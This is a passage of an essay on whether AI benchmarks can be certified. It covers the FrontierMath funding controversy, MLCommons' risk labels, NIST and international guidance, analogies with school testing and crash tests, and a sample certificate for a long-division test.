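An organisation can be independent of AI companies in most of its work and still depend on one for a particular benchmark. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI and the benchmark's developer had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

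Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. But Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen, to check the company's results.

A holdout set is a sensible answer to the worry about training, though it can detect only fairly large effects. If a model scores about 50% and Epoch compares 250 problems that OpenAI has seen with 50 that it hasn't, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points. A 30-point rise from training would be obvious, but a 5-point rise would probably go unnoticed.

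The secrecy did real damage, because readers in December 2024 had no way to know that OpenAI, which announced the score, had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. But *The Benchmark Trap* goes too far in arguing that behaviour like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Epoch has since publicised the errors in its own benchmark, and a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, came first on the corrected version. Neither would be likely if OpenAI controlled the results.

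A funder also influences measurement by choosing what to pay for. OpenAI paid for hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, which were well suited to showing off the models it was building. A holdout set can't correct for the absence of benchmarks that nobody funded. The easiest remedy for a funder's other influences is to require disclosure of each benchmark's funders, its owner and everyone who has seen the items.

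### MLCommons and its risk label

The programme that looks most like certification is the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which MLCommons announced in February 2026 with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Under the plan, a developer would first take practice tests and use the results to improve its model, then take an official test that produces a verified result. A risk label would summarise that result for non-specialist buyers. MLCommons also plans versions for different regions, languages and industries.

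An AI system's label would be only as good as the test behind it, and practice tests make the quality of that test harder to judge. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 10% of risky prompts, and practice removes four fifths of the failures on the kinds of prompt it covers. If the official test contains only those kinds, the model's failure rate on the test falls to 2%. But if half of the risky prompts from real users are of other kinds, its failure rate in use is still 6%. MLCommons could check for this by including some kinds of prompt in the official test that never appear in the practice tests.

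Google and Microsoft also sell AI systems that such a label would rate, so buyers should know who sets the pass marks. This doesn't make the programme biased, since competing companies may monitor one another.

MLCommons is also helping to write international standards. It reports that two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, now cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, though being cited as an example doesn't show that a benchmark is valid. MLCommons describes a third document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as "Defining Good Benchmarks", which sounds like something a certifier could use.

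ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes it with a different emphasis. The title concerns the quality of AI systems that turn text prompts into text, and the abstract covers red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and how to interpret results. In June 2026 the document was an approved work item with a working group's draft, an early stage in ISO's process. Nobody can certify a benchmark against it yet, and the final text may focus more on assessing systems than on choosing tests.

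### What public bodies are willing to say

The US government's main guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on it from January to March 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* still linked to the initial draft. The guidance is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results.

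NIST has since issued two more drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which was open for comment until February 22, covers how to evaluate uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do something. Both are guidance for people who want to run their own evaluations. The four-stage method comes close to addressing whether a test suits a use, but leaves each organisation to decide that for itself.

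NIST also runs tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported the launch of its AI Technology Evaluation in July. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them on data they haven't seen, in a closed environment to prevent contamination. The first tasks cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), genomics and events in videos. Outside organisations can supply data for new tasks, and NIST publishes the results.

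NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, though it suggests that some generalisation may become possible once there are many more datasets. It also says that NIST doesn't endorse any product and that nobody should present its reports as endorsements. So a developer can truthfully advertise its score on the genomics task, but can't claim that NIST considers the model good at genomics.

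Other US efforts disclose less. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not released the framework, its metrics or a start date. Secrecy protects test questions from contamination, but outsiders can't judge what a pass means without knowing the metrics. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark from Scale AI and NIST's advanced AI centre. DualChem should help agencies judge models' chemistry risks. Scale also built SWE-bench Pro, so an agency would be wise to ask for an item audit rather than rely on the centre's name.

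The international network, which consists of nine countries and the European Union, completed its guidance in July 2026. This guidance goes furthest in telling evaluators how to choose a benchmark. It advises them to write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, compare that claim with the evidence on how the benchmark was built and validated, and inspect the items by hand where possible. It also advises them to record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly, measures something related or predicts an outcome. An evaluator who did all this would have much of what a certificate needs. But the guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators would still need a way to decide what a score shows.

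A companion article from France's AI evaluation institute partly fills this gap. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the article advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change that decision.

According to the network's guidance, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. A result is internally valid if it is sound under the conditions of the test, and externally valid if it also holds in the real world. A test with a wrong answer key would lack internal validity, and a slice without remainders could lack external validity.

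This is the most demanding rule of the group. It requires an AI developer that signs the voluntary code to show that its own evaluations are valid for the risks it is assessing, but it doesn't produce a certificate that anyone else could rely on for another use.

### School exams and crash tests

Education has had longer than AI to work out who should vouch for a test. Three American professional associations issue the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, but they don't certify tests. Under the Standards, publishers have to supply evidence for the interpretations of scores they recommend, and a user who interprets the scores in a new way has to justify it. For example, a school that used a reading test to choose pupils for a mathematics class would have to find the evidence itself.

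Public bodies sometimes judge whether a school test suits its use. The US Department of Education, for example, has outside experts review each state's evidence, including evidence of validity, for the tests that federal law requires. This is feasible because the law specifies how the tests are used, the pupils form a definite population and each state has written down what they should learn. Unlike "general reasoning", a curriculum slice has similar advantages, since its owner can list the topics and knows which models trained on them.

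Car safety offers another model. Euro NCAP has published crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but a good rating helps sell cars. Volvo got the top rating five months after manufacturers objected that the tests were too severe for any car to get it. Euro NCAP has changed the tests many times and tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

Crash testers have a big advantage over AI evaluators because they can measure the forces on a dummy and compare ratings with injuries in real accidents, but manufacturers can still design for the test. In 2016 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took seven small SUVs with good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner and repeated the crash on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The original ratings were accurate for the driver's side, but a buyer who assumed they also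 applied to the front passenger would have been wrong about six of the seven. The institute could expose this by moving the crash to the other side, much as an AI evaluator can change the numbers in a long-division problem.

### The case for a certifier and the objections to it

The best argument for a certifier is that most buyers can't check benchmarks themselves. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of 200 items, an audit takes 100 hours. If 50 companies want to use the test, most of them would skip the audit in practice, and if they all did one, they would spend 5,000 hours on work that one certifier could do in 100.

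The EU's AI Act adds to the need for trustworthy benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the Act depends on them to help establish whether high-risk systems are accurate and secure, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The researchers, who work for the European Commission but don't speak for it, reviewed about 100 studies critical of benchmarks and sorted the problems into nine groups, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. They conclude that benchmarks deserve as much scrutiny as the models they test.

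They found those studies by following references from well-known critiques, so the review shows the many ways benchmarks can go wrong but not how often they do. The range of problems is still a good reason for a regulator to check a benchmark before writing it into a rule. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025), which summarizes the work, says that helping to assess which benchmarks can be trusted is an important task for policymakers.

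A benchmark's validity depends on its use, so nobody can certify it once for everyone, but a certificate can name the use it covers. Much of the work also carries over between uses. A certifier could confirm that the answer key is right, measure the grader's errors and check whether test items have leaked. Each buyer would then check whether the items resemble its own work. Schools and test publishers already divide the job in roughly this way.

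Certificates also need an expiry date, because they can become wrong over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance every three months that a leak, a new shortcut or a change in the models makes a certificate wrong. The certificate then has an 81% chance of still being right after six months, 66% after a year and 43% after two years. A test can also lose its grader. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of toxic language, relies on an online scoring service that is about to close.

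The most serious objection comes from *The Benchmark Trap*, which argues that whoever sets the benchmarks has the power to decide what counts as progress, and that this favours rich laboratories and the English language. Certification could make this worse, because a company would have less reason to improve its model's Swahili if only the English test were certified.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, add that AI companies describe their own evaluations in the language of technical standards. Real standards get their authority from slow negotiation among manufacturers, users, regulators and others with a stake in the result. In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then test who meets it, but in AI the test often comes first and takes the standard's place. Abdu and Jacobs doubt that making evaluations look more like standards would fix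 this, because the resemblance would also give the evaluations more authority. They want public deliberation over what a system should achieve before anyone writes the test.

Their argument is strongest for words like "safe" and "fair", where people disagree about values and a certifier would be settling that disagreement for everyone. It is much weaker for long division, where the correct answers are not in dispute, although people may reasonably disagree about how many mistakes a company should tolerate.

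Having several certifiers would spread the power, but would let benchmark owners shop for a favourable one. If each of five certifiers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad benchmark, an owner who applies to all five has a 41% chance of getting it approved. Certifiers would have to publish their refusals as well as their approvals, and take their fee before deciding.

The objections rule out certifying a benchmark as simply "good", but most of them do not rule out a certificate that covers one narrow claim, states what it excludes, and expires after a short time.

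### A certificate for the long-division slice

Suppose the company has corrected its long-division slice and added problems with remainders. It wants to let customers use models from its own family to draft invoices, which a clerk will check. A certificate for that use might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A covered system that scores at least 90% on version 2 of the slice, with the named harness and no calculator, will usually get at least 85% of the long divisions on customers' invoices right |
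| Systems covered | The company's text models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that trained on the long-division stage but not on the test's templates |
| Evidence | The item audit, grader check, leak check and comparison with real invoices described below |
| Exclusions | Decimals, percentages, other companies' models, use without a clerk, and rankings of systems that pass |
| Signatories | An outside evaluator for the evidence, and the company's billing manager for the 85% target |
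| Expiry | June 30, 2027, or earlier if items leak, the harness changes, or the company changes its training method |

To decide what the test should contain, the company collected 1,000 divisions from real invoices and found that 60% left a remainder. It therefore wrote 120 of the 200 items to have remainders, and used a separate template for each item. Two programs written by different engineers produced the same answers for all 200 items. The outside evaluator then marked 300 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts and disagreed with the grader on one. To check for leaks, the evaluator wrote 200 new problems after training had ended, and the models scored about the same on them as on the original test.

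The comparison with real invoices is the most important part. The company ran 30 versions of its models on the slice, and 12 of them scored at least 90%. Each of those 12 got at least 89% of 400 invoice divisions right. The margin of error on 89% is about 3 points, so even the weakest of them is just above the 85% target after subtracting it.

Twelve successes out of 12 is limited evidence because 12 systems is a small sample. If only 78% of all passing systems met the target, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing 12 successes in a row, which is why the claim includes the word "usually". To show that at least 95% of passing systems meet the target, the company would need 59 successes out of 59. Adding more division problems wouldn't help, because the sample is made up of systems. Even 12 may overstate the evidence, because versions of one model share most of their training and tend to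 succeed or fail together.

The certificate needs two signatures because it contains two kinds of judgement. The outside evaluator can vouch for the evidence and should list who paid for the work and who has seen the test items. But choosing 85% is a business decision that depends on how many mistakes a clerk can catch, so someone who knows the billing work has to take responsibility for it.

Now suppose a new version of the model scores 93%, and the company has an attested record of the run. The record establishes the score, and the certificate provides the premise that covered systems with such a score can usually do the divisions on customers' invoices. Together they give the company good reason, until the end of June, to tell its customers that the model can usually do these divisions. If the company gives the model a calculator in March, or a customer stops having a clerk check the invoices,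 the record will still be accurate but the certificate will no longer apply.
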